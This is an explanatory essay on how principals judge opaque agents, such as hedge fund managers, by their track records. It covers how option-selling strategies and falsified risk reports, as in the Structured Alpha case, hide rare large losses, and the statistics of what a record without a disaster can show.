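# Judging opaque agents by outcomes and the problem of hidden tail risk

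## Why results are used to judge work that cannot be seen

A pension fund puts $100 million into a hedge fund, a private investment pool that may trade in almost anything and tells outsiders little about its trades. Once a month the manager reports one number, the return. After five years the trustees of the pension fund have sixty numbers, most of them small gains. They never see the trades, and most of them could not follow the trades if they did, so they must use the returns to decide whether to leave the money where it is, add to it or take it out.

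In economics, the pension fund is called a principal, a person or body that hires, funds or relies on another to act for it. The manager is its agent, and an opaque agent because the fund cannot see or cannot understand the manager's methods. The sixty returns are the manager's track record, the series of past results by which a principal judges an agent. Shareholders are in a similar position with a chief executive, and the public is in a similar position with the companies that develop artificial intelligence. Most people know those companies by their products' test scores, their revenue and whether anything has gone badly wrong yet.

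Tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss, makes this way of judging dangerous. The risk can be open, as when a company insures a single oil rig. It is hidden when it does not show in the results the principal observes, whether or not the agent knows about it. A skilled, careful manager and a manager with a large hidden tail risk may well send the trustees the same sixty numbers.

### Hidden actions and hidden ability

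The trustees cannot see how much research the manager puts into a trade, what the fund has promised to pay if markets fall, or how able the manager is. Pay affects a manager's actions but not their ability, so a principal worried about actions thinks about the contract, while one worried about ability thinks about whom to hire and how much money to hand over. The manager's track record combines the effects of actions, ability and luck.

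Economists have developed the most detailed theory of hidden action. In the basic model, the payoff depends on the agent's effort and on chance, and the principal sees only the payoff. A flat wage gives the agent no reason to work hard. Tying pay to the payoff gives him a reason, but it also exposes him to risk, which he dislikes and the principal must compensate him for bearing. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, showed that an additional signal allows a better contract if and only if it carries information about the agent's action beyond what the payoff already carries. Pay should depend on any such signal, however noisy, as long as it costs nothing to collect and use.

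In Holmström's example, a repairman is paid more the longer a machine keeps running. If the owner can find out which part failed, the contract should use that information, so that for the same running time the repairman earns more if the fault lay in a part outside his control. By the same rule, a principal should ignore results that give no evidence about what the agent did. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes a policyholder who can make a break-in less likely but cannot influence how much damage the burglars do. Only the break-in itself, not the size of the damage, is evidence about the policyholder's precautions, so the policyholder should pay a fixed deductible and the insurer should pay the rest.

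The best contract in this model bases the agent's pay on how probable the observed result is under high effort compared with low effort. If a prudent manager and a reckless one at the hedge fund would each report a gain of 1% in almost any month, that gain gives the trustees almost no evidence about which of them they have hired, so it should hardly affect pay.

Results alone are enough in some special cases. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring adds nothing when the link between action and payoff is certain, or when the agent is indifferent to risk. An agent indifferent to risk can in effect rent the business from the principal for a fixed sum, then keep any profit and bear any loss. This arrangement does not work for a rare loss many times larger than everything the agent owns.

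Outside those cases, Holmström concluded that even casual supervision helps, though the theorem does not quantify how much. The 1979 paper also points to the common practice of saving effort by investigating only when the result is bad enough. This is sensible for ordinary slackness, but it fails against hidden tail risk because nobody investigates a manager whose returns never dip.

Holmström's basic model leaves out ability, but investors clearly judge it by past results. Rajan (2005), in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, noted that they move money towards managers with high past returns because they believe these managers have "hot hands", although there is little systematic evidence that past performance carries over into the future.

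### When results are good evidence

Principals still use results, for understandable reasons. Results cost little to collect, because the fund has to keep accounts anyway. They take no expertise to read, so a trustee who could not value a bond can still see that 9% is more than 6%. They are also hard to dispute, since a manager who lost money can explain the loss but cannot deny it.

Inspecting the work itself has none of these advantages, as Holmström found in his first job, at Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate with twenty to thirty factories. He was a 23-year-old mathematician, and head office sent him to the factories to gather data for a large planning model. The staff wanted to know which numbers to supply so that the model would allocate their factory the resources they thought it needed. Holmström came to doubt the data for both technical and strategic reasons, and advised the company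 to drop the project. People can also game results. In his lecture, Holmström cites the bank Wells Fargo, where some managers sold phony accounts to increase their bonuses.

How far a principal can trust honest results depends on four conditions. The outcomes should be frequent, so that luck averages out. They should arrive before the principal has to decide. They should be roughly independent, so that a hundred results provide close to a hundred pieces of evidence. And the kind of failure the principal fears should have had a real chance to occur more than once within the record.

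A surgeon who has done hundreds of similar operations nearly meets all four. Patients die or survive within weeks, mostly for reasons particular to each patient, and deaths are common enough to count. *Feasibility of Comparing the Results of Pancreatic Resections between Surgeons* pooled 21 studies covering 6,727 patients who had part of the pancreas removed, and found an average short-term mortality of 3.1%. At that rate, a surgeon would expect about nine deaths in 300 operations, and twenty would be a serious warning.

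Even here, judging by results requires many cases. According to the same review, if a test is to wrongly flag no more than one competent surgeon in a thousand, a surgeon with only 50 operations must have a mortality rate more than five times the average before it stands out. That means roughly eight deaths where one or two would be normal. Critics made this complaint when the National Health Service in England began to publish death rates for individual surgeons in June 2013. *Individual surgeon mortality rates* describes a study from that time which concluded that the figures could create false complacency. The difficulty comes from having too few operations to count, so counting more would solve it.

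An insurer that covers a single earthquake zone cannot learn from a few more years of results whether its premiums are adequate. It may hold many thousands of policies, but one earthquake would hit them all at once, so they provide little more evidence than a single policy would, and that earthquake may not come for decades. Oregon State University's *Earthquake Insurance* explains that fire and motor insurers have enough claims to estimate their losses, but catastrophe insurers do not and so cannot set a realistic premium.

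From 1969 to the end of 1993, an insurer in California could have built up twenty-five annual results without a loss on the scale of the earthquake that struck Northridge, in Los Angeles, in January 1994. Insurance Journal (2001) reported that claims eventually reached $15.3 billion, while all California insurers together had collected $3.95 billion in earthquake premiums from 1969 through 1994. Carrier Management (2014) concluded that the industry had badly underestimated the risk. The comparison is a little unfair, and Kunreuther (1998), in *Earthquake Insurance Protection in California*, cautions that one should compare the payments only with the premium volume of the time. Still, nobody could have learned the size of the shortfall from the twenty-five annual results.

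### Options, leverage and the measures investors use

Options, which are traded in financial markets, work much like earthquake policies. An option gives its buyer the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price by a stated date. A call option is a right to buy, and a put option is a right to sell. Suppose a share index stands at 100 and a put on it has a fixed price of 80. The buyer will use the put only if the index drops below 80. The seller takes a fee now, perhaps 1, and in most years owes nothing. If the index falls to 50, the seller owes 30. Like an insurer, the seller of an option takes a fee now and promises to pay if a stated event occurs.

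Leverage is the ratio of an investor's total positions to the investor's own capital. A fund with $100 million of its own and $400 million of borrowed money has a leverage of five, and a 10% fall in its positions wipes out half its capital.

Investors rarely look at raw returns alone. Excess return is the return above that of a stated benchmark, so a fund that makes 9% when its benchmark makes 7% has an excess return of two percentage points. The Sharpe ratio adjusts for risk by dividing the average return above the riskless rate (roughly what short-term government debt pays) by the standard deviation of returns, a measure of how widely they vary around their average. With a riskless rate of 3%, an average return of 9% and a standard deviation of 6%, the ratio is 1. If the standard deviation were 3%, the ratio would be 2. The returns of someone who sells puts and has not yet had to pay out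 vary very little, so the ratio can be high despite the risk of a large loss.

Value at risk is the loss that a bank or fund expects to exceed on only a stated share of days. If the one-day value at risk is $5 million at the 99% level, losses should exceed $5 million on about one day in a hundred. The figure does not show how far above $5 million those losses could go.

Hedge fund managers often charge "2 and 20", which is 2% of assets each year plus 20% of profits. On $100 million that grows by 10%, the manager collects $2 million from each part. If the fund loses 40%, the investors bear the loss and the manager still collects the 2%. (Rajan's paper gives 1% as the typical fixed part.) According to the Leap Blog's report of a talk by Rajan (2006), low interest rates give managers more reason to seek risk, because they can no longer earn their usual fees from safe assets.

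### Rajan at Jackson Hole

Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, brought these elements together in August 2005 at the annual symposium for central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. That year's symposium honoured Alan Greenspan, who was soon to retire as chairman of the Federal Reserve.

The speech *The Greenspan Era* (2005) begins its argument with pay. Bank managers of the 1950s and 1960s earned largely fixed salaries and feared a run by depositors, so they had little to gain from risk and much to lose. Investment managers had since taken over much of the public's savings, and their pay rose more with high returns than it fell with low ones. Investors also compared them with their peers. Such a manager gains by taking risk that investors do not see, because the extra return then looks like skill.

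Ordinary risks show up in a manager's regular reports as uneven monthly returns. Rajan argued that tail risks are the easiest to conceal because they pay well nearly all the time. The speech gives the example of a manager who guarantees someone else's debt. The manager collects premiums, the portfolio looks no more volatile than before, and the manager seems to outperform competitors until the borrower defaults. By then, it is too late for investors to act on what they learn. Estimating a manager's true performance would take far longer than the period over which the average manager expects to collect rewards.

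Rajan's paper offers two pieces of evidence. In 1994 several American money market funds, which investors treat as riskless, nearly fell below their standard value of $1 a share. Their managers had used risky derivatives to raise returns, and the Federal Reserve then raised interest rates quickly. Parent companies rescued some of the funds. The other evidence concerns hedge funds that bet on small price gaps between similar bonds. Their worst average month between 1990 and 1997 was a loss of 2.58%, but they lost more than twice as much in both September 1998 (6.45%) and October 1998 (6.09%). These figures show the pattern of returns but not the managers' motives. Rajan allowed that some managers may honestly have believed that their positions offset one another, as positions often do until a crisis moves all prices in the same direction.

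Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, replied in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005) that most asset managers work for institutions that mean to stay in business for a long time, and that many deal with sophisticated counterparties. Such employers and clients have every reason to stop managers from disguising risk, and Kohn expected them to insist on pay schemes that did so. This is the best general argument against Rajan, but it depends on whether employers and clients can tell when managers are disguising risk. Rajan doubted that they would even try hard enough, because investors already in a fund benefit when its short-term results attract new money, which lowers average costs.

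Kohn also rejected what he took to be nostalgia for bank-dominated finance. He noted that Japan, which had kept the old model, had suffered more from financial trouble in the previous fifteen years than any other rich country. The point is fair, and it extends to salaried bankers. A loan is much like a guarantee, because it earns interest now and any default comes years later. A bank that rewarded its staff for growth in lending, even if only with promotions, was rewarding them for results that left out later defaults. Rajan did not want the old system back, and called it very inefficient.

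Kohn's evidence about the state of the world in 2005 was weaker. He observed that output and inflation had varied less over the past twenty years and that asset prices had shown no clear upward trend in volatility. But one would expect a long calm whether or not tail risk was building up. As Rajan put it, "The absence of volatility does not imply the absence of risk". The years 2001 to 2003 were a real test and gave Kohn a better case, because lenders kept lending while share prices fell steeply and defaults rose. But Rajan had already questioned in his speech whether it was the right test, since a shock to credit might do more damage than a shock to shares.

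Since the 2008 crisis, Rajan's speech has been treated as a prophecy. PBS NewsHour's *What worries India's top banker?* (2013) said that no one had wanted to hear it, and The Week's *How an Indian predicted at Jackson Hole a future danger the world* (2026) presents it as a warning that the world refused to heed. Rajan describes a more mixed reaction in an interview with Joseph Walker, *Raghuram Rajan — Debt, Monetary Policy, and Unintended Consequences*. Greenspan was obviously not pleased, and Walker recalls that the economist Lawrence Summers called the premise slightly Luddite. Other listeners thought there was something in it but did not know what anyone could do. Rajan had not said when the danger would arrive, and he meant the speech as a description of the financial system. He told Walker that at any moment some fifteen people are warning of disaster, and one of them will almost always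 turn out to be right.

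## How rare large losses can be turned into a steady record

Rajan described the manager who collects premiums until a borrower defaults, but did not work out how good such a manager could look, or for how long. Dean Foster and Peyton Young worked this out in *The Hedge Fund Game* (2007), using an invented fund manager called Oz who has no investment skill. Oz manages $100 million of other people's money for the customary "2 and 20" fee, with the stated aim of beating one-year government bonds by at least 10% a year. The fund will run for five years, and investors can leave at the end of any year.

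### Oz's hedge fund

Oz starts the year by selling binary calls, options that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Each call pays $1 million if an event with a 10% probability occurs by the end of the year. The event could be an unusually large rise in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. Buyers pay the expected value of each call, which is 10% of $1 million, or $100,000.

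Oz borrows nothing and sells only as many calls as he can pay in full. He puts the investors' $100 million and the buyers' fees into Treasury bills (short-term government debt) that yield 4%. If he sells *c* calls, he may owe *c* million dollars, and he holds 100 + 0.1*c* million. He therefore reaches his limit when *c* = 100 + 0.1*c*, which is about 111 calls.

There is a 90% chance that the event does not happen and Oz owes nothing. The $111.1 million has grown to about $115.5 million, so his investors see a return of 15.5% in a year when government bonds paid 4%. There is a 10% chance that the event happens. Oz then pays the buyers $111 million, and the investors have only the year's interest left, about $4.5 million. Foster and Young call this generous, because he could have sold four more calls against that interest, reported more than 16% in a good year, and left the investors with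 nothing in a bad one.

In a good year, Oz takes 2% of the fund plus a fifth of its 11.5-percentage-point gain over the benchmark. These fees come to about 4.3%, and the fund grows by 11.2% after they are paid. Each year has a 90% chance of being good, so he has a 59% chance of five good years in a row, in which case the fund closes on schedule without anyone discovering the risk.

Foster and Young put his expected fees over the five years at more than $19 million, including the chance of a crash. In the first year he has a 90% chance of collecting $4.3 million, worth about $3.9 million on average. In each later year the fund is less likely to exist but larger if it does. The two effects almost exactly cancel, since 0.9 × 1.112 is very nearly 1, so his expected fees stay at about $3.9 million a year and total a little over $19 million.

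The investors do much worse. Their expected first-year return before fees is about 4.4%, hardly more than they would have earned from Treasury bills, and Oz's expected fees take nearly all of it.

### The piggy-back theorem

Oz can choose the size of the excess return he shows in his good years. Suppose a skilled manager ends a year with *x* times what the benchmark alone would have produced, so *x* = 1.03 means an excess return of 3%. Foster and Young proved that a manager with no skill can reproduce any series of these factors, *x*₁ to *x*ₜ over *t* years, with probability 1/(*x*₁ · *x*₂ · … · *x*ₜ). They call the method a piggy-back strategy because the unskilled manager copies a skilled manager's returns without knowing how the skilled one earns them.

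The proof repeats Oz's trade with adjustable numbers. Suppose the fund starts the year with *w* dollars and the target is *x*. The manager picks an event with probability 1 − 1/*x* and sells calls that each pay $1, plus a year's benchmark return on that dollar, if the event happens. At a fair price, each call brings in 1 − 1/*x* dollars. To cover *c* calls in full, he needs the starting money plus the proceeds to equal *c* dollars, so *w* + *c*(1 − 1/*x*) = *c*, which gives *c* = *xw*. He then has *xw* dollars invested in the benchmark asset, though his investors supplied only *w*.

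With probability 1/*x* the event does not happen, so he keeps everything and the fund ends the year with exactly *x* times what the benchmark would have produced. If the event happens, the buyers take the whole fund. He repeats this each year with the next target and a new event, so his chance of surviving several years is the product of the yearly chances. Oz's target is 115.5/104, or about 1.11, which gives him a 1/1.11, or 90%, chance of surviving the year.

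An unskilled manager cannot improve on these odds. Fair bets do not change the fund's expected value relative to the benchmark. If the fund has a probability *p* of reaching *x* times the benchmark and its value cannot fall below zero, then *p* times *x* cannot exceed 1.

Foster and Young tabulate the chance that a piggy-back strategy runs its full term without a crash:

| Excess return per year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
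|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

A manager who fakes 3% a year for ten years goes unexposed with probability 74%, and one who fakes 10% a year with probability 39%. Spectacular results over two decades are hard to fake. But many investors would be delighted with 3% a year above the benchmark for ten years, and three out of four fakers would manage it. (How far such a record should change an investor's mind also depends on how many fakers there are.)

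More frequent reports do not make this trick harder. A manager who has to report daily needs only a tiny excess return each day, and can fake each day's return with near certainty. Over a year the daily probabilities multiply to the same 1/*x* as before. The sixty monthly numbers therefore protect a pension fund's trustees no better than five annual ones.

Given these probabilities, the imitator's expected fee is at least 74% of the total fee a skilled manager would collect by earning 3% a year for ten years. *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) showed that no pay scheme based only on return histories can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. Skilled managers can also use the imitator's strategy to add fake excess returns to their real ones.

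Oz is an invented example, and Foster and Young doubt that real managers do anything so transparent. But a manager can get nearly the same position as the seller of a binary call with ordinary options, by selling one call and buying another with a slightly higher fixed price.

### Capital Decimation Partners

Andrew Lo, a finance professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had already tried a version of the idea on real prices. *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (Lo, 2001) presented the record of an imaginary fund, Capital Decimation Partners, from January 1992 to December 1999. The fund returned 2,721% over the eight years, against 367% for the S&P 500. It lost money in 6 of the 96 months, while the index fell in 36. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.94, compared with 0.98 for the index.

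Lo then revealed the strategy. Each month the fund sold put options on the S&P 500 that expired within three months and had a fixed price about 7% below the index. It started with $10 million, and the exchange's collateral rules determined how many puts it could sell. Lo had the fund hold about $1.66 of capital for every dollar of collateral the exchange required.

The fund made its first sale in December 1991, with the index at 387. It sold 2,300 put option contracts, each covering 100 units of the index, with a strike price of 360 and a fee of $4.625 a unit. By the middle of January the index had risen to 419 and the same options cost $1.125 a unit. The fund had made $805,000, or 8.1%, in a month. If the index had instead fallen 19%, to 312, by the time the options expired, the fund would have lost everything. The S&P 500 had fallen about 20% in one day in October 1987, but its worst month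 in the eight years Lo covered was a loss of 8.9%.

An attentive investor could have seen signs of trouble in the fund's monthly returns, which varied more than the index's, with a standard deviation of 5.8% against 3.6%. In August and September 1998, when Russia's default on its debt upset markets around the world, the fund lost 18.3% and then 16.2%, roughly twice the index's loss or more in each month. But it gained 27.0% in October and 22.8% in November, and finished the year up 87.3%. Anyone who looked only at the annual return or the Sharpe ratio would have missed the trouble.

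Lo conceded that most sophisticated investors know this trick, and that a list of the fund's positions would reveal it. So he invented Capital Decimation Partners II, which could show investors every position without revealing its risk. It trades ordinary shares in 500 companies. Lo printed its weekly holdings in one of them, called XYZ, over six months. At the start, XYZ costs $40 and the fund owns 7,057 shares, worth about $282,000. When the price drops from $40.25 to $36.50 in a week, the fund uses borrowed money to raise its holding from 5,850 shares to 33,013. When the price recovers to $41.25, it keeps only 2,441. A casual reader would think the manager was buying shares when they were cheap and selling them when they were expensive.

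The manager is copying the sale of a put by a method that option dealers call delta hedging. While the share price is far above the put's fixed price, the seller loses very little if the share falls by a dollar. Each further dollar of decline costs the seller more as the share price nears the fixed price. An investor who starts with a few shares and buys more each time the price falls has the same pattern of losses. The trades in XYZ copy the sale of a two-year put on 10 million shares at a fixed price of $25. The seller of such a put in effect promises to pay up to $250 million for shares that might by then be worth far less.

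A list of current holdings doesn't show the danger, which comes from the purchases the manager will make if the price keeps falling. The copy is imperfect because in an overnight collapse the fund would lose only on the shares it already held. In a decline slow enough to trade through, it would keep buying as the price fell. To see the risk, an investor would need to know the trading rule or infer it from how the holdings, cash and borrowing change together.

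### Raising a Sharpe ratio without skill

Capital Decimation Partners had twice the index's Sharpe ratio although its returns were more volatile. Another reason this kind of strategy scores well is that the standard deviation counts unusually good months as risk, just as it does unusually bad ones. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) illustrates this with an imaginary analyst who always knows which half of the companies in an industry will do better over the coming year. The analyst buys those, bets against the rest, and never has a losing year. On American share prices from 1981 to 1999, this would have returned about 64% a year in the typical industry. Yet the Sharpe ratio is only 4.26 for all industries combined and about 2.5 in some industries, while ordinary strategies tested on past prices often reach between 1 and 3. The analyst's best years lower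 the ratio because they raise the standard deviation.

A manager can therefore improve the Sharpe ratio by selling calls that pay out only if the market rises a long way, which gives up the best outcomes in exchange for a fee. Selling puts brings in further fees in all but the worst markets. Goetzmann and colleagues derived the mixture of the two, in unequal amounts, that gives the highest Sharpe ratio a manager can expect without any skill. It produces regular modest profits with an occasional crash. A manager who has fallen behind can best repair the ratio by borrowing to take larger positions. Selling options this way raises the ratio even over a record long enough to contain the expected number of crashes, and raises it more over a short record that happens to contain none.

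*Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (Ingersoll and Welch, 2007), a later article by the same team, found that managers can game several other popular measures, even when trading is expensive. It also proposes a measure that managers cannot expect to game. This measure resembles the average of a power utility function over the return history, so a large loss lowers the score more than a gain of the same size raises it. That removes the reward for selling off the best outcomes. The measure still uses only past returns, so a crash that hasn't happened yet does not lower the score.

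Goetzmann and colleagues cite the case of the Art Institute of Chicago, which lost nearly $43 million by trusting a hedge fund with a high Sharpe ratio. The fund, Integral Investment Management in Dallas, was run by Conrad Seghers, a former biologist who boasted in 1998 of the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry. According to the newspaper account they cite, Seghers told museum officials that he could guarantee 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets, and that the fund could lose money only if certain shares fell by more than 30%. Anyone who sells put options with strike prices far below the market price could describe the business in much the same way.

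### Evidence from real hedge funds

*Risks and Portfolio Decisions Involving Hedge Funds* (Agarwal and Naik, 2004) compared hedge fund returns with those of simple option strategies. It found that many of the strategies funds use in share markets have payoffs like those of someone who has sold a put on the market index. Lo's article gives an example from 1996 to 1999, when an index of hedge funds that bought shares in emerging markets gained about 0.16% for each 1% rise in the S&P 500 and lost about 1.49% for each 1% fall. These figures cover less than four years, including the Russian crisis, so a few terrible months could account for much of the gap.

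Jurek and Stafford (2013), in *The Cost of Capital for Alternative Investments*, asked whether an investor could have matched the returns of the whole hedge fund industry by selling puts. They used two broad indices of hedge fund returns from 1996 to 2010 and added back an estimate of the fees. Then they simulated a rule that sells a put on the S&P 500 every month and keeps its capital in riskless assets. They tried strike prices that averaged between 4% and 13% below the index, and for each they chose the leverage that matched the hedge funds' average return.

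Because of that last step, the match in average returns is not evidence by itself. The timing of the losses is better evidence. The simulated put sellers lost money when hedge funds did, in August 1998 and in the autumn of 2008. They roughly broke even after the internet bubble burst, and did well in booms. Jurek and Stafford also ran a fairer test on narrower indices of funds that deal in shares. They set the rule using data up to June 2003 and checked it on later years. The rule matched the funds' risks and returns better than the standard statistical models did.

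The standard models fit better than put selling by the usual measure, explaining between 68% and 82% of the quarter-to-quarter variation in the broad index's returns, against roughly half for put selling. Adding put selling to them doesn't improve the fit. Jurek and Stafford answer that these models also need an unexplained bonus of 7% to 10% a year before fees, which nobody could have earned by holding the assets in the models. Without the bonus, the standard models explain 55% on average and put selling explains 50%. Put selling also doesn't explain some of the ups and downs of the calm years between 2002 and 2007. It seems to describe the behavior of hedge funds as a group well in a crisis but only passably the rest of the time.

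How skilled the managers look depends heavily on how their risk is measured. By the standard models, investors had earned 3% to 6% a year after fees above what they should have required for the risk. Jurek and Stafford recalculated the return that an endowment with a third to a half of its money in hedge funds should demand for bearing this kind of crash risk. Investors had earned 0.6% to 2.5% a year less than that, a shortfall too small to distinguish statistically from zero.

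This evidence does not show that the average hedge fund is like Lo's Capital Decimation Partners. The simulated strategy that best matched the industry had a leverage of about two, while Jurek and Stafford put the leverage of Lo's fund at about seven by the same definition. The worst fall in the hedge fund indices was about 20%, while shares fell by about 50%. An index also averages over many managers, so it cannot show what any one of them did.

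Foster and Young feared that the hedge fund industry could fail like George Akerlof's market for "lemons", in which buyers cannot tell bad used cars from good ones and the price of both collapses. Their concern was that an unskilled manager can set up a fund cheaply and collect enormous fees. Yet hedge funds still held about $2 trillion at the end of 2010, after a severe financial crisis. Either there were fewer unskilled managers than Foster and Young had feared, or investors had not noticed them.

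### Structured Alpha

Oz reports his returns truthfully and discloses nothing else. The managers of Structured Alpha, a group of funds that traded complex combinations of options, also sent investors risk reports, including estimates of how much the funds would lose in a crash. The funds belonged to Allianz Global Investors U.S., part of the German insurance group Allianz. About 114 institutions invested, including pension funds for teachers, clergy and bus drivers. By the end of 2019 they had put in about $11 billion, and they paid more than $550 million in fees.

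According to the American securities regulator, the SEC (2022), the managers falsified these reports for years. In one report, they changed the estimated loss in a crash from 42.15% to 4.15% by deleting the 2. When the funds lost 18.26% in a single day, the managers halved the 18 and reported a loss of 9.26%. Investors lost more than $5 billion when markets plunged in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

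The company admitted that it had defrauded investors over several years and had failed to put key risk controls in place. It agreed to plead guilty, to pay more than $1 billion to settle the SEC's charges, and, together with its parent, to pay more than $5 billion in restitution. The SEC (2025) lists the three managers' criminal sentences in its account of the final judgments against them. Gregoire Tournant, the lead manager, received 18 months of home incarceration and had to forfeit $17.6 million. Trevor Taylor received probation and forfeited $13.5 million. Stephen Bond-Nelson received three months of home confinement and forfeited $1.6 million.

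Holmström's theorem implies that a principal should want an estimate of crash losses, because it gives information about what the agent is doing that calm returns do not. In this case the estimate was worthless because it came from the managers themselves. The true returns were also less smooth than Oz's. A loss of 18% in one day would have alarmed most trustees, so the managers had to falsify the track record as well as the risk reports.

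### Insurers and honest managers

Selling protection against disaster is a respectable business, as Lo points out with the example of catastrophe reinsurers, which insure other insurers against earthquakes and hurricanes. They take on the same kind of risk as Capital Decimation Partners, but they know how large and how likely the losses are, and they hold enough capital to cover them. The Northridge earthquake suggests that Lo somewhat overstates how well insurers know these risks. Selling protection can also be a sensible investment. Jurek and Stafford found that index puts had been somewhat expensive. Investors who put half their wealth into selling them earned roughly a fair return for the risk, and those who put in less earned more than that. A pension fund could reasonably decide to sell some puts itself, with a sum it could afford to lose and without paying anyone 20% of the profits.

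Selling options isn't wrong in itself, but the seller needs enough capital to cover its promises, and the people who supply that capital need to know what it backs. Lo's first fund started with only $10 million to back promises that could in principle have cost it $83 million. Oz has enough capital to pay everyone who buys a call from him. But his investors think they are paying for skill and, unlike a reinsurer's shareholders, do not know that their money backs the promises being sold.

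Honest managers can also create hidden tail risk. Foster and Young distinguish con artists, who know they cannot beat the benchmark, from unskilled managers, who wrongly believe they can. Under the usual fees, both earn the most from strategies with a small chance of a large loss, and their investors do equally badly.

A manager can take on this kind of risk honestly and without trading options. Some funds specialise in merger arbitrage, which means buying shares in a company that has agreed to a takeover, usually for slightly less than the bidder has offered, and collecting the difference when the deal closes. Jurek and Stafford explain that deals are more likely to collapse when the stock market falls, so the strategy as a whole behaves like selling puts on the index. A manager who has done this through ten calm years may sincerely credit the profits to careful reading of merger contracts,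 and may be partly right.

The trustees' job is harder in one respect when a manager is honest, because there is no deception to uncover. The managers of Structured Alpha altered documents, which investigators were able to find. A background check on the merger specialist would find nothing, and if the trustees asked how much the fund could lose in a crash, the specialist would answer honestly but might be badly wrong.

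## What a record without a disaster can and cannot show

The merger specialist's ten calm years are evidence against a very high chance of a crash. Suppose the chance of a crash in any one year is a constant *p*, and the years are independent. The chance of *n* calm years in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would have produced the record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 26% for ten years.

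Over a long record the limit is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this shortcut to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death. They advised using it only for more than 30 cases.

| Quiet years | 95% upper limit on the yearly chance | 3/*n* |
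|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

The limit is not an estimate of the yearly chance of a crash. If that chance were 5%, ten years would still pass without a crash 60% of the time, and a chance of zero would fit such a record best. To rule out a yearly chance above 1%, trustees would need about 300 quiet years, and they would have to be sure they would have noticed a crash.

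Monthly reporting does not tighten the limit, because sixty quiet months still allow a chance of up to 45% a year.

Measuring a small chance takes even longer than ruling out a large one. Lo supposed that a rare event has a true probability of 5% a year, and that an investor estimates it from the share of years in which it happened. Over *T* years, the standard error of that estimate, its typical distance from the truth, is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*T*. For a standard error of one percentage point, *T* must be 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01², or 475 years. Even then, the investor could say only that the true figure was probably between 3% and 7%.

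Risk managers often avoid waiting for a longer record by assuming that returns follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. They then need only the average and standard deviation, which they can estimate from a few years of data, to calculate the probability of a disaster. Lo objects that hedge fund returns are far from normal and include many more extreme results than a normal distribution would produce.

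### How far a good record should move an investor

Unlike the analysis above, Bayes' rule takes account of what the investor believed before seeing the record. It multiplies the investor's initial odds that a manager is skilled by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the record if the manager is skilled divided by its probability if not.

Foster and Young's theorem implies that a mimic can show a 3% excess return every year for ten years with probability 0.74. Suppose a skilled manager would produce the same record with certainty. The record then multiplies the odds that a manager is skilled by only 1.34, the ratio of the two probabilities. If ten of a hundred managers are skilled and the other ninety are mimics, all ten skilled managers and about 67 of the mimics will have the record after ten years. An investor who picks one of these 77 at random has a 13% chance of getting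 a skilled manager, up from 10% before anyone had a record. That chance would reach one half only after about 74 years of unbroken 3% excess returns.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that every unskilled manager is a mimic. Suppose instead that the ninety unskilled managers pick shares at random and have an even chance of beating the benchmark each year. Only about one in a thousand would beat it ten years running, so a manager who had done so would be skilled with a probability of about 99%. In a mixed group of ten skilled managers, nine mimics and 81 random pickers, the figure is about 60%. An investor therefore needs some idea of how many managers are selling tail risk, whether or not they know it, and the returns themselves do not supply it. (The assumption that skilled managers never miss their target is generous to them. If they sometimes did, an unbroken record would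 be weaker evidence of skill.)

The standard statistical test for excess returns treats the part of a fund's returns that the market does not explain as independent and normally distributed, but a manager can choose a strategy that violates both assumptions. *A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) proposes a test that makes neither assumption. It relies on the fact that an unskilled manager has at most a 1/*x* chance of reaching *x* times the benchmark. To pass at the usual 5% level, a fund must therefore grow to twenty times what the benchmark alone would have produced. That takes about 31 years at 10% a year above the benchmark and 101 years at 3%, so few investors will ever see a fund pass.

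### Dependence, change and the peso problem

All these calculations treat the years as independent trials of the same gamble, which usually overstates how much the record shows. Suppose the merger specialist's fund has completed 300 deals without a serious loss. If the deals were independent, the upper limit on the chance of a serious loss would be about 1% per deal. But deals, like earthquake policies, tend to produce losses at the same time, so 300 deals in a rising market may provide little more evidence than one trial. Lo drew the same lesson from the summer of 1998, when securities that had seemed unrelated in normal times began to move together.

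*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model with one parameter for the overall chance of failure and another for the chance that one failure follows another. In the extreme case, every test has the same result as the first. A system with a one in 10,000 chance of failure then has a 99.99% chance of a perfect record, whether the record covers ten tests or ten million. Real tests are rarely that dependent, but the case shows that more tests of the same kind may add no evidence.

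A limit based on the past ten years applies to the eleventh only if the fund still holds similar positions, with similar leverage, in similar markets. A manager whose good record attracts money may have to invest ten times as much as before, in which case the old returns come from what is effectively a different fund.

Even if nothing changes, a clean record can put an upper bound only on the estimated frequency of disasters, not on their size. A fund with a 2% yearly chance of losing a tenth of its value loses 0.2% a year on average, while one with a 2% chance of losing everything loses 2%. Ten years without a disaster are equally likely in both cases, so they cannot distinguish between them. They also cannot give a reliable estimate of the average return, because the average may depend mostly on a year that has not happened yet. In Oz's good years, for instance, the return was more than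 three times his true average.

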